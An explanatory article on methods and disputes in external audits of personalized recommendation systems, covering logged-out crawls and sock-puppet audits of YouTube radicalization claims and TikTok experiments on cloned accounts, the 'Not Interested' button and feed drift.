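# Methodological disputes in external audits of personalized recommendation systems

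## What an external audit of a recommender measures

A recommender selects and ranks the items a platform shows to a user, such as the videos on YouTube's homepage, the posts in a social media feed, or the products beside an Amazon listing. Large platforms personalize these selections, so two people who open the same page at the same time see different things. An external audit is a systematic test of a recommender by people who do not work for its owner. Academics and journalists run many of these audits, usually without the company's help. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) sets audit and data-access duties for very large platforms and search engines.

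The best-known dispute in the field concerns YouTube. In *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?*, Haroon, Chhabra and colleagues (2022) reported that its recommendations lead users, especially right-leaning users, to increasingly radical videos. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) reported that the recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch. Both teams used automated viewers, but they did not measure quite the same quantity, so both findings could be true. The first team tested whether the recommended videos drift as a viewer follows them, while the second compared the recommended videos with the ones that real people had gone on to choose. Recommendations could in principle drift toward the extreme and still be milder than what the most partisan users choose for themselves.

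### Where the word "audit" comes from

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) brought the term "audit" to internet platforms, taking its meaning mainly from social science rather than accounting. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing. Researchers later sent employers pairs of equivalent résumés, one under the name Emily and one under the name Lakisha, and compared the replies. They chose at random which employer got which name, and the résumés matched in everything else that mattered, so a systematic difference in replies would point to the name. Designers of audit studies keep the statistics simple partly because the studies are often used in court.

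The paper opens with the example of SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines launched in 1960. Travel agents later noticed that the first flight on the screen was often an American Airlines flight, even when it was longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The company's president told Congress that this preferential display was the competitive reason for building the system. In 1984, US regulators ordered that the sorting criteria be disclosed to anyone who asked.

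Sandvig and colleagues doubted that disclosure of that kind would work for modern platforms. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. The code alone also may not show what a ranking algorithm does, because that depends on the data it processes. Reddit had published most of its ranking code, and expert programmers still disagreed in public about what one part of it did. The paper therefore proposed returning to the method of the housing studies, varying the input and watching the output. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up with the same main title, defines an algorithm audit as repeatedly and systematically querying an algorithm and inferring its hidden workings from the outputs. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) and other audits use this definition.

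Audits of platforms differ from audits of landlords in two ways. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was across many landlords, none of whom mattered much individually, whereas an algorithm audit usually targets a single company and can expect that company to fight back. Personalization also makes one person's experience a poor guide to whether the system has a problem. Sandvig and colleagues describe the "reply girls" of 2012, YouTube uploaders who marked their videos as responses to popular clips so that the recommender would be more likely to show them next. A viewer who got such a video after a news clip could have got it for any number of reasons, so only a pattern across many viewers would show a problem with the system.

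### How a recommender fills a page

A platform cannot score every item it holds each time someone opens the app. *PLUM* (He, Heldt and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at YouTube and Google DeepMind, describes candidate generation, which picks plausible videos from a corpus of billions, followed by pre-ranking and ranking. On a typical platform, the first stage leaves a few hundred candidates, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to engage with each one, mostly from how similar users treated similar items. Further rules adjust the order, for example to stop one creator from filling the page or to try out a topic the user has never seen.

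Recommendations depend mostly on the record of viewers' behaviour. YouTube tells creators that its system uses what viewers watch and for how long, what they search for and like, and what they ignore or dismiss, so recommendations that nobody clicks also provide data.

The "YouTube algorithm" is in practice several systems. According to YouTube's help page, homepage recommendations rely primarily on watch history, while up-next recommendations, shown beside or after the current video, rely mainly on that video. The Shorts feed is another personalized surface. *Tokens are All You Need* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes separate ranking applications for the homepage and the watch page, and only the watch-page model takes the current video as an input. An auditor who follows up-next links for a week therefore learns little about the homepage. If the auditor switches off watch history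 on an account with no significant past activity, the homepage may show only a search bar and a menu.

### The feedback loop

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, give a notation that makes the auditor's difficulty easier to see. Write $S$ for the account signals, meaning attributes that the platform can read or infer, such as age or location. Write $H_{t-1}$ for the interaction history up to the previous step. The recommender is an unknown function $\mathcal{A}$ that maps the two to a probability distribution over items. The platform draws an item $Z_t$ from that distribution, the user responds with an action $B_t$ according to some behavioural policy $\pi$, and the pair joins the history:

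$$Z_t \sim \mathcal{A}(S, H_{t-1}), \qquad B_t \sim \pi(Z_t), \qquad H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{(Z_t, B_t)\}.$$

A recommender's output is a distribution because its recommendations are partly random. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that two accounts with the same profile and viewing record would still not get identical recommendations.

A fixed classifier, by contrast, might be a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The auditor writes the whole application, submits it, changes one field and submits it again. The model retains nothing from the first submission, so any difference in the result comes from the changed field.

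None of this applies to a recommender. The auditor cannot write the history $H$ freely, because the platform's earlier choices supply much of it. The auditor also cannot repeat a query under the same history, because the first response and the reaction to it are now part of $H$. The only way around this is to run several accounts in parallel. There are also far too many possible histories to test. A user who picks one of ten videos, twenty times in a row, has $10^{20}$ possible paths, and even a well-funded audit will observe only a few thousand of them.

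A toy model, known as Pólya's urn, shows how much the feedback loop alone can change what users are shown. A platform carries only cooking videos and political videos, and each account starts with one of each in its history. At every step, the recommender shows a political video with a probability equal to the political share of the history so far, and the user watches whatever is shown. After 100 views, every total from 0 to 100 political videos is equally likely. Averaged over many accounts, half of the videos watched are political, the same as the starting share. Yet about one account in nine has watched 90 or more political videos, although every account started with the same history and behaved in the same way. If users instead skip half of the political videos, and skipped videos are not added to the history, the political share of recommendations drifts toward zero, even though the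 recommender's code is unchanged.

Real recommenders are far more complicated than the toy model, but the model shows why the Knight First Amendment Institute essay attributes rabbit holes to the interaction between the algorithm and the user rather than to either alone. Some accounts in the model end up with almost nothing but politics, even though the code does not favor politics and the user has no preference for it.

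For an auditor this means that a finding about $\mathcal{A}$ always comes with a $\pi$ attached. Suppose the feeds of a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old differ. The platform may treat the two ages differently, or the two people may simply click on different things. Morosini and colleagues, who use AI agents to hold behaviour constant, define the quantity that would separate these explanations as

$$\Delta_\pi = m_\pi(s_1) - m_\pi(s_0),$$

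where $m_\pi(s)$ is the expected value of whatever the auditor measures, such as the share of political posts, for an account that shows the platform signal $s$ (here, one of the two ages) and behaves according to $\pi$. Behaviour stays the same and only the signal changes. Most audits, they argue, let both vary together. The resulting comparison is still valid as a description, but it cannot tell which of the two produced the gap.

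A second, slower loop runs through the whole population of users. Companies retrain their models on recent behaviour that earlier recommendations have already shaped, which is the central problem in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017). Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, include the same periodic retraining in their model of online retail. Training on YouTube is fast, with the retrieval model of He and colleagues using roughly 250 million examples a day. Because the function $\mathcal{A}$ changes over time, both it and any audit of it should be dated. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) objects to one-off audits partly for this reason.

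### Four quantities that audits can estimate

A study's estimand is the exact quantity it tries to estimate. Much of the disagreement about recommenders arises because people use the same word, usually "radicalization" or "amplification", for different estimands.

Exposure is what the recommender shows. An audit might measure it by counting how many of the first 20 videos on a retired teacher's homepage promote a conspiracy theory. Auditors still have to decide what counts as exposure, because users may never notice a video far down the page. Morosini and colleagues count a post once the browser has displayed it and their software has logged it, with no minimum viewing time, though other auditors might reasonably require one.

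Consumption is what the user watches, reads or clicks, such as how many minutes of conspiracy videos the teacher watched in March. Exposure can be a very bad proxy for it. The Knight essay estimates that on most platforms people engage with fewer than one in a hundred of the posts recommended to them. Even a perfect record of consumption does not show what the recommender contributed. To measure that, the auditor needs a counterfactual, which is what the same user would have watched under a different condition, for example with recommendations switched off. Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that if a viewer who ignored all recommendations would have ended up with equally partisan videos, then the partisan videos in the record of a viewer who used recommendations are no evidence against the recommender.

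Amplification is more exposure than under a stated baseline. Example: how much more often do conspiracy posts appear in the teacher's ranked feed than in a chronological feed of the accounts she follows? Morosini and colleagues express it as a ratio,

$$A = \left(\frac{\bar r_{\text{ranked}}}{\bar r_{\text{chronological}}} - 1\right) \times 100\%,$$

where each $\bar r$ is the average share of posts of the given type. Say that 12 in 100 posts in the ranked feed are political, against 8 in 100 in the chronological one. The ratio gives amplification of 50 per cent. If politics makes up 15 in 100 of all posts on the platform, though, the same ranked feed *under*-represents it by 20 per cent. Both figures are correct, and a headline that leaves out the baseline has no definite meaning.

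The fourth estimand is the effect on beliefs, such as whether the teacher trusts election results less after six months with the recommender than she would have without it. The notation above has no symbol for a belief, and most audits cannot measure beliefs. Haroon and colleagues test for radicalization by checking whether the recommendations become progressively more extreme. This measures exposure but not its effect on beliefs, since someone could scroll past every one of those videos, or watch them all and come away disgusted.

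### Four sources of evidence

External auditors have four main ways to measure these quantities. A logged-out crawl collects recommendations automatically, without an account or a deliberately built viewing history. A sock puppet is an account or browser profile that the auditor runs to imitate a user, and auditors call it "trained" once they have given it a history. Real users can supply their own histories through data donation or panels. In data donation, volunteers share their platform records through an export file or browser extension. In a panel, researchers recruit a group of users and record their browsing over time. With platform data access, the company provides researchers with data or experiments, either by agreement or because the law requires it.

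| Source | What the auditor controls | What the auditor observes | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged-out crawl | Starting items, place, time and number of requests | Recommendations to a visitor with no built-up history | Most personalization; what people would click |
| Sock puppets | The account's history, stated attributes and behaviour | Exposure on each surface the account visits | Whether real people behave this way; whether the platform has spotted the account |
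| Histories from real users | Whom to recruit and what to record | Real consumption, and exposure too if the tool captures it | What the same people would have watched otherwise; often, what they saw and passed over |
| Platform data access | The research question and sometimes the experimental condition, within the company's terms | Logs or experiments on large numbers of real users | Whatever the company does not record or release |

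Most of these designs have precursors among the five sketched in the 2014 paper. Its scraping audit resembles the logged-out crawl, its "noninvasive user audit" resembles data donation, and its sock puppet audit is still called that. Sandvig and colleagues also described the code audit and the crowdsourced audit, in which paid or volunteer testers carry out instructions on a platform. They thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, partly because they read US computer-misuse law as threatening researchers who ran scripts but not human testers who did the same things. They found this distinction absurd and called for "regulation toward auditability", including legal exceptions for audits in the public interest.

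The methods in the table trade off control against realism. Aarne (2022), in *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets*, a master's thesis written alongside a journalistic investigation, notes that sock puppets capture personalization that scraping misses and allow causal tests that crowdsourced data usually cannot support. However, their scripted behaviour may not resemble any actual person's. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, add that some platforms might detect the puppets and treat them differently. Using real users improves ecological validity, which is how well a test setting predicts what happens in ordinary use. But other influences also act on real users during the audit, which *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) calls a lack of isolation.

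The choice of data source also limits what an audit can measure. A crawl or a sock puppet can measure exposure, and amplification if the auditor collects a baseline, but it cannot measure consumption, because the auditor's script determines what gets viewed. Measuring consumption requires data on real people's viewing, and measuring beliefs requires surveying people before and after exposure, ideally with a comparison group. A company can randomly assign real users to different versions of its recommender, which would answer the causal question more directly than anything an outsider can build. Morosini and colleagues rate such experiments as the strongest design for identifying causes, but note that they are rare and that the platform decides whether they happen.

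## The case for logged-out crawls

A logged-out crawl is the cheapest way to audit a recommender. Defenders of the method argue that it shows the system's default behaviour, free of any one person's tastes. Another team can repeat the crawl later from the same starting points, and nobody has to recruit volunteers, invent a personality for a test account or ask the company for permission. *Algorithmic Extremism* (Ledwich and Zaitsev, 2019) describes the recommendations an anonymous viewer gets as a neutral baseline. *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues, 2019) makes a more modest case, presenting its crawl as a framework that others can rerun over time and later extend to personalized recommendations.

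Outsiders were collecting YouTube recommendations in bulk by 2016. According to The Markup's *Investigating YouTube's Ideological "Rabbit Hole"* (2022), the former Google engineer Guillaume Chaslot reported after that year's US election that more than 80 per cent of the recommended videos he had gathered on the two candidates favoured Donald Trump, whichever candidate's name the search began with.

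### From seed channels to random walks

The auditor first picks seed channels, often from lists published by journalists or watchdog groups, and follows recommendations from them to find more. People then label the channels by political type. A crawler visits each page many times, because recommendations vary between visits, and saves what it finds.

These records become a graph. Each channel is a node, and an arrow from channel $i$ to channel $j$ has a weight $P_{ij}$, the share of the recommendations on $i$'s pages that lead to $j$. A simulated viewer starts somewhere and picks each next channel at random with those probabilities. After thousands of such random walks, the auditor can count how many walkers are in a given group of channels $C$ at step $k$, or how many have visited it at least once by then. The second quantity is reachability:

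$$R_k(C) = \Pr(X_t \in C \text{ for some } t \le k),$$

where $X_t$ is the walker's position at step $t$. The two counts can differ a good deal. If every step carried an independent 1 per cent chance of landing in $C$, only 1 per cent of walkers would be there at step five, but 4.9 per cent would have been there at some point.

A random walk therefore assumes an odd behavioural policy. The walker has no preferences and never searches, and its earlier steps do not alter later recommendations. This is a poor model of an adult following the news, but it may be a fairer model of a toddler using a tablet. Papadamou (2021), in *Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube*, concluded from random browsing that young children who start from harmless videos are likely to come across disturbing ones.

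### Walks and commenters in the Ribeiro study

Ribeiro and colleagues asked whether YouTube users move toward the Alt-right, a loose white supremacist movement whose videos they used as a proxy for extreme content. They labelled 84 channels as Alt-right, 112 as "Alt-lite" (creators who disavow white supremacy but entertain related ideas) and 85 as "Intellectual Dark Web" (academics and podcasters, such as Jordan Peterson and Joe Rogan, who discuss controversial subjects). They added 68 media channels for comparison. Two of the researchers did most of the labelling, watching at least five minutes of each channel. The two agreed on about 76 per cent of channels and settled the rest by discussion.

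Between May and July 2019, the crawlers collected 19 rounds of video recommendations and 22 rounds of the channel recommendations that YouTube displayed on channels' own pages. The team connected through seven locations in four countries. It visited channels in random order because YouTube can still build a short-term profile of a browser without an account during a session. The team then ran 10,000 five-step walks from each type of channel.

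| Start of walk | Group reached within five steps | Channel recommendations | Video recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-lite | Alt-right | about 4% | about 0.05% |
| Intellectual Dark Web | Alt-lite | 25% | about 7% |
| Media | Intellectual Dark Web | 2.5% | about 4.5% |
| Media | Alt-lite | just under 1% | about 1.5% |

The two columns of results come from slightly different simulations. In the channel graph, a walk ended when it left the labelled channels. In the video graph, so many recommendations led outside (81 per cent of those from Alt-lite videos) that the team did not let the walker leave. Letting it leave would have lowered the 0.05 per cent figure further. The team considered the channel walks more realistic and gave them more weight.

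The paper's best-known finding, that users migrate from milder to more extreme videos, comes from a separate analysis of 72 million comments, not from these walks. The team took people who had commented only on Alt-lite or Intellectual Dark Web videos in 2017 and looked for them the following year. About 12 per cent of those it could still track, more than 60,000 people, had commented on Alt-right videos. Commenters who started on media channels did so much less often. Roughly 40 per cent of Alt-right commenters in 2018 had earlier commented only on the two milder groups.

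This is evidence about what people watched, or at least what commenters watched. It contains no recommendations, so it cannot show what caused these people to migrate. Ribeiro and colleagues say that their work gives little insight into why the migration happens, and that their recommendation data do not support strong claims. Ledwich and Zaitsev also doubted that comments are a good measure of viewing, because Peterson's most popular video had 4.7 million views but only ten thousand comments, and because people often comment to pick a fight. Ribeiro and colleagues had anticipated the second objection by reading 900 random comments, only five of which criticized the video. That is fairly good evidence that few commenters were there to pick a fight, but it does not show that commenters are typical viewers.

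### Ledwich and Zaitsev's flows

Ledwich and Zaitsev crawled up-next recommendations for 816 political channels. Most had over 10,000 subscribers, and at least 30 per cent of each channel's content dealt with US politics or culture. They and a volunteer applied 18 labels to the channels, from "Libertarian" to "White Identitarian", and kept a label where a majority agreed.

They ran no random walks. They estimated impressions, the number of times that viewers of video $A$ were offered video $B$:

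$$I_{A \to B} = \frac{r_{A \to B}}{r_A} \times v_A \times 10,$$

where $r_{A \to B}$ is the number of recommendations the crawler recorded from $A$ to $B$, $r_A$ is the number from $A$ to anything, $v_A$ is $A$'s view count, and 10 is the number of recommendations counted per video. If a video has a million views and a fifth of its recommendations lead to $B$, the estimate is two million impressions. Summing over videos and subtracting the flow in one direction from the flow in the other gives each category's net gain or loss.

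Mainstream outlets gained recommendation traffic, while independent creators on both the left and the right lost out. The algorithm recommended partisan right-wing videos to viewers of conspiracy channels an estimated 5.5 million more times than it recommended conspiracy videos to viewers of partisan right-wing channels. Fox News received over half of the recommendations to the partisan right. White Identitarian and conspiracy channels received almost none. The paper concluded that the algorithm "actively discourages" visits to extremist content.

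That wording is stronger than the data support. The study tested and rejected the claim that YouTube exposes users to more extreme content "than they would otherwise seek out". Testing that claim requires evidence of what users would have sought out on their own, but a crawl includes no users.

### Why the two crawls disagree

Neither study used personalized recommendations, so personalization cannot explain their opposite headline findings. Some of the difference comes from how they labeled channels. Stefan Molyneux's channel, with 193 million views, is Alt-lite in the Ribeiro study and an example of White Identitarian in Ledwich and Zaitsev's. On its own, that difference should have made Ledwich and Zaitsev's result the more alarming one. The treatment of mainstream news has the opposite effect. CNN and Fox News are missing from the Ribeiro study's list of its most-viewed media channels,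 apparently because the team dropped outlets with more than 15,000 videos. A recommendation from an Alt-lite video to Fox News would then have counted as "Other" in the Ribeiro study and as a push toward the mainstream in Ledwich and Zaitsev's.

The unit of measurement matters at least as much, because the same recommendations can seem to lead people away from fringe videos when counted as impressions and towards them when counted as walks. On an invented platform, mainstream videos get 20 million views a day and fringe videos get 1 million, with ten recommendations beside each video. Half of the recommendations beside fringe videos lead to mainstream ones, and 1 per cent of those beside mainstream videos lead to fringe ones. Each day, the platform shows 5 million recommendations from fringe to mainstream videos and 2 million in the other direction. Yet about 5 per cent of five-step walks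 that start from a mainstream video reach a fringe one.

The studies also counted different kinds of recommendations. The Ribeiro walks reached the Alt-right at a noticeable rate only through channel recommendations, which Ledwich and Zaitsev did not count. Jonas Kaiser and Adrian Rauchfleisch also followed channel recommendations, which often led to the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones, according to BuzzFeed News' *How YouTube's Channel Recommendations Push Users To The Fringe*. The Ribeiro crawl and the Ledwich and Zaitsev crawl both measured video recommendations, and in both, almost none led to the most extreme channels.

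The crawls' dates may explain some of the remaining difference between their results. Ledwich said he was studying the algorithm of late 2019. By then, YouTube had been changing its recommendations and had removed a few of the Alt-right channels in the earlier sample. Still, *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics on the Formation of Extreme Ideologies* (2026) cites Ledwich and Zaitsev as suggesting a decline in rabbit holes, as if the two crawls had measured the same thing at different times.

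### The objection that nobody logged in

Ledwich and Zaitsev released their paper on 24 December 2019, and Ledwich announced on Twitter that YouTube's algorithm had a "deradicalizing influence". The reaction was quick and mostly hostile. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had spent a year studying the subject with students, objected that the study had no real users and no model of how users behave, so "whatever they measured, it's not radicalization" (Tubefilter, 2019). Kevin Roose, whose *New York Times* profile of a radicalized YouTube viewer Ledwich had attacked, argued that only personalized data collected over time could answer the question.

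*Algorithmic Extremism* doubts that YouTube would use vastly different criteria for anonymous and logged-in viewers, citing a description of the system by its engineers. This is the weakest of several arguments made in the study's defense. McCann points out in *A critique of "Algorithmic Extremism"* that the same description lists watch history among the system's inputs. The mistake also affects the study's impressions formula, which multiplies the views of real, mostly personalized audiences by recommendations that only an anonymous visitor would get.

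Ledwich's other, better reply was that much of the research behind the radicalization theory also used anonymous data, as he told CJR in *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020). The Ribeiro walks did, and a critic who rejects one crawl for lacking a login should be equally wary of the other. In a joint post reported by Quartz, he and Zaitsev defended a purely empirical count of recommendations as useful in its own right. Zaitsev also told a reporter that they did not really claim that YouTube deradicalizes people, only that it was a leap to say it radicalizes them.

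Some critics also overreached. Tubefilter wrote that the algorithm was "literally incapable" of leading a logged-out user to increasingly radical videos, but the Ribeiro channel walks did find such paths. Personalization might make those paths more likely or remove them, and a logged-out crawl cannot show which. *Recommender systems and the amplification of extremist content* noted that both studies lacked personalization, included it in its own experiment, and found that YouTube did promote extreme content.

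McCann suggested fixing *Algorithmic Extremism* without new data, by rewriting its abstract so that every conclusion applied only to users new to the platform. With that restriction the finding is informative, because it shows that a newcomer who lands on a conspiracy video is mostly recommended cable news and other established outlets. Repeated crawls can also show whether this default has changed, and a walk can show that a path exists. They can't show how many people take the path, because that depends on what people click. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ledwich allowed that YouTube might radicalize more than a system with no recommendations would, if users click on radical videos whenever they appear. Ledwich would call that user demand rather than a rabbit hole.

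### A feed that is the same for everyone

The login objection does not apply when every user sees the same feed. Reddit's r/popular, for example, collects trending posts from across the site and ranks them the same way for everyone. Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, used Reddit's API to save the feed's top 100 posts every two minutes for about eleven months from March 2022. They collected 224,121 snapshots and drew a random sample of 10,000 posts from them. They did not need sock puppets because their program recorded the same ranking that users saw.

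Their models used a post's features at one moment to predict whether it would still be near the top two minutes later. Doubling the number of comments in the previous ten minutes was associated with 19 per cent higher odds of staying in the top 50. In the final version, published in May, Chan and colleagues (2026) confirm that recent comments help posts stay and climb. In the earlier version, doubling the share of toxic and moderator-removed comments was also associated with 17 per cent higher odds of staying in the top 10, but the final version reports no significant evidence that such comments help posts stay on the feed. Both versions use 10,000 posts from eleven months of snapshots, so the change presumably came from the analysis.

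A complete record of a ranking still leaves its causes uncertain. In the 2025 version, doubling a post's score (upvotes minus downvotes) was associated with roughly half the odds of staying in the top 50. Chan and colleagues suspected that score was a proxy for something they had not measured, and noted that their models left out the competing posts. Effects on readers are even harder to establish, because comments can lift a post and a high position can attract comments. They left the effects on individual users to future controlled experiments.

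Feeds like this are becoming rarer. In December 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, said that r/popular "sucks" and announced that personalized feeds would replace it as a default, according to The Express Tribune's *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds* (2025). In April 2026 Reddit began removing links to r/all, a similar feed with fewer filters. TechRadar's *Reddit is closing down its unfiltered r/all page of trending posts* reports that r/popular was still available but might be affected by further changes.

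## The case for sock-puppet accounts

Defenders of sock puppets propose that auditors create an account's history themselves, because a logged-out crawl has almost no history and a real person's history is full of influences that an auditor cannot see. If two accounts are alike except that one has watched conservative videos and the other progressive ones, a consistent difference in their recommendations must come from the platform's response to those videos. Haroon and colleagues described trained puppets in 2022 as a middle ground between crawls and real users. A trained puppet sets off the feedback loop that real users experience, which a crawler does not, but it has no tastes of its own that could explain the outcome.

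This control also lets auditors study kinds of users who never volunteer. Morosini and colleagues point out that researchers who recruit participants can test only the kinds of users in their sample. Auditors who use sock puppets can create whatever kind of account they need. They also don't need the company's cooperation, although Meßmer and Degeling note that most platforms forbid sock puppets in their terms of service.

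### How a puppet audit works

The auditor starts with a clean browser or a new account and gives it a history, usually by making it watch videos on a chosen subject. Some auditors then wait a day to give the platform time to process this history. The puppet then opens the homepage or feed under study, and the auditor's software records what appears. From then on, the puppet follows a fixed rule, such as playing whatever comes next, or watching every cooking video to the end and skipping the rest. This rule is the behavioural policy $\pi$ from the notation above.

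Any other difference between the accounts can spoil the comparison, so auditors run matched accounts at the same time, from the same country and on the same kind of device. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, each puppet ran in an isolated browser on a machine inside the country. The team used each puppet only once so nothing from one test could carry over into the next.

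Because recommendations are partly random, the auditor needs several copies of each account to learn how much difference chance alone produces. If $\bar Y_1$ and $\bar Y_0$ are the average outcomes in two groups of accounts, the estimated effect and its standard error are

$$\hat\Delta = \bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{s_1^2}{n_1} + \frac{s_0^2}{n_0}},$$

where $s$ is the spread between accounts in a group and $n$ is the number of accounts, not the number of videos. Each recommendation depends on the earlier ones, so a long feed holds less information than its length suggests. If videos in the same feed have a correlation of just 0.05, two feeds of 200 videos carry about as much information as 37 independent videos.

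Auditors who script an account's history may still vary more than one thing at a time. A script for an older conservative often changes both the declared age and the clicks, and Morosini and colleagues object to this mixing of signal and behaviour.

Puppet audits also take a lot of work. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* required roughly nine person-months, over five months, to repeat earlier audits.

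### One hundred thousand puppets on YouTube

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 puppets in five ideologies, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 randomly chosen videos from its category for 30 seconds apiece, or 50 minutes in total. The videos came from politicians, news outlets, pundits and journalists. Because the team could not complete phone verification for 100,000 Google accounts, it left the puppets signed out and relied on browser cookies for personalization.

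To sort videos by ideology, the team looked at who had shared them on Twitter. It counted how many well-known left-wing accounts ($L$) and right-wing accounts ($R$) these people followed, and calculated

$$\text{slant} = \frac{R - L}{R + L}.$$

The score runs from −1 to +1. Videos below −0.6 counted as very left, and those at +0.6 or above as very right.

After training, each puppet loaded the homepage. It then opened a random training video and followed the up-next recommendations for up to 20 steps, as autoplay would.

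| Result | Very-left puppets | Very-right puppets |
|---|---|---|
| First homepage recommendation is from the puppet's own category | 58.0% | 65.5% |
| Share of the first eight homepage recommendations from that category | 33.6% | 48.0% |
| First homepage recommendation is from the opposing side | 16.2% | 8.3% |
| Average slant of own-category videos, start to end of the trail | −0.75 to −0.79 | +0.77 to +0.79 |
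| Up-next recommendations to "problematic" channels | 17,374 | 22,146 |

The homepage clearly reflected the training, but the rest of the evidence is more mixed. According to the abstract, congenial recommendations (those that match the puppet's ideology) increase deeper in the trail for right-leaning users. This claim is based on the share of very-right videos at each step divided by their share among the starting videos, which the team had picked at random. For very-right puppets, the ratio jumped to 1.7 after one step, as soon as YouTube began choosing the videos, but was down to about 1.37 after 20. This is good evidence that YouTube personalizes its recommendations, but it does little to show a rabbit hole.

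The videos did not become much more extreme either. The shifts in slant were statistically significant, but Haroon and colleagues thought they were too small to matter politically. The measure was not very sensitive, because it averaged only the videos in the puppet's own category. For very-right puppets, the average had to fall between +0.6 and +1, whatever else appeared in the trail.

The 2022 and 2023 versions of the paper used the same number of puppets and video views. The 2022 version found shifts of 0.06 on the left and 0.05 on the right, and reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical" content. The 2023 version found shifts of 0.04 and 0.02 and reported no meaningful increase. All of these shifts are small on a scale that spans two points, so the later wording fits both sets of numbers better.

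The team also checked recommendations against a list of 4,150 channels that earlier studies had placed in categories such as "Conspiracy", "QAnon" and "Alt-right". These channels made up 1.2 per cent of up-next recommendations at the first step and peaked at 2.5 per cent at the tenth. Even so, 36.1 per cent of all puppets met at least one. The share was 32 per cent for left and centre puppets and 40 per cent for very-right puppets. As in the random walks, small chances add up over many steps. If each of 20 steps carried an independent 2 per cent chance of meeting such a channel, about a third of the puppets would meet at least one.

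How worrying the 36.1 per cent figure is depends on the list of problematic channels. The list includes socialists, religious conservatives and the Intellectual Dark Web, so a puppet offered a single Joe Rogan interview could count towards that figure. But it probably misses some problematic channels late in the trail, since earlier studies had classified 37.9 per cent of the channels at the first step and only 21.6 per cent of those at the twentieth.

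Haroon and colleagues also suspected a right-wing bias. Centre puppets got a centrist video as their first homepage recommendation 30.1 per cent of the time, and a right or very-right one 44.4 per cent. A smaller group of about 30 puppets watched equal numbers of very-left and very-right videos, and their homepages leaned heavily to the right. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* reached the opposite conclusion with 360 bots, each with its own Google account and phone number. Both teams controlled their accounts' histories, so controlling them is not enough to establish which way the recommender leans. The two audits differed in how they classified videos and in whether the puppets were signed in.

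### Cloned accounts and the "Not Interested" button

The ideal experiment would copy one account several times and treat each copy differently. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) copied TikTok accounts by recording which videos an account had watched or skipped in its main feed, the For You page, and reproducing that record on new accounts without playing the videos again. To test the method, they made four clones of an account that had watched cooking videos and compared the next 200 videos TikTok had lined up for each account. The clones received about as many cooking videos as the original, and far more than three accounts with no history.

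Cloned sock-puppet accounts start from the same recorded behaviour, so comparing their feeds comes close to querying a recommender twice under the same history, although the feeds still differ by chance.

Kaplan and colleagues used the clones to test whether users can get rid of a topic they no longer want. For each of three topics, cooking, fitness and sports betting, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 videos, and then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Cooking and betting each rose to 44.5 per cent of the feed, and fitness to 38 per cent. In the feeds of accounts that skipped everything, cooking made up 8.5 per cent and the other two topics 1.5 per cent each.

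Some clones then skipped every video. Others watched the videos on the topic but marked each one "Not Interested", an option found in TikTok's share menu or by long-pressing the video. In a first trial, cooking made up 30.5 per cent of the feed for clones that kept watching, 16 per cent for those that skipped, and 4.75 per cent for those that used "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking.

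The team then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. After another 200 videos, some of the clones went back to watching videos on the topic. The team counted a "relapse" when one of them got significantly more of these videos than a matching clone that was still rejecting them.

| Topic | Button worked better than skipping | Relapse after skipping | Relapse after using the button |
|---|---|---|---|
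| Cooking | 3 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The significance tests overstate their certainty because they treat every video as an independent observation, so the agreement between runs is more convincing than any single test. How bad a relapse is remains debatable too, since a user who starts watching cooking videos again has given TikTok a reason to recommend more of them. Relapses are more concerning with betting, where someone trying to quit may watch a video in a weak moment, but relapses were least common for betting.

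### Fifteen days of drift

Cloning shows how a feed responds to one change in behaviour. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, kept behaviour constant and tracked how feeds changed over time. They ran 68 accounts from US addresses. Most had an assigned position on a polarising topic: flat-earth theory, vaccines, climate change or US politics. Each account searched for its topic, then watched, liked and bookmarked 25 videos that matched its position. A day later, it began spending about an hour a day on the For You page, usually for 15 days. It used a language model to choose videos, watching only those that matched and skipping most others.

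Cooking served as a neutral comparison. Half of the 64 accounts in the main group started with both cooking and a polarising topic. Around 70 per cent of the content in their feeds soon matched these interests, but almost all of it was about cooking. Another 25 videos on the polarising topic after the third day made little difference.

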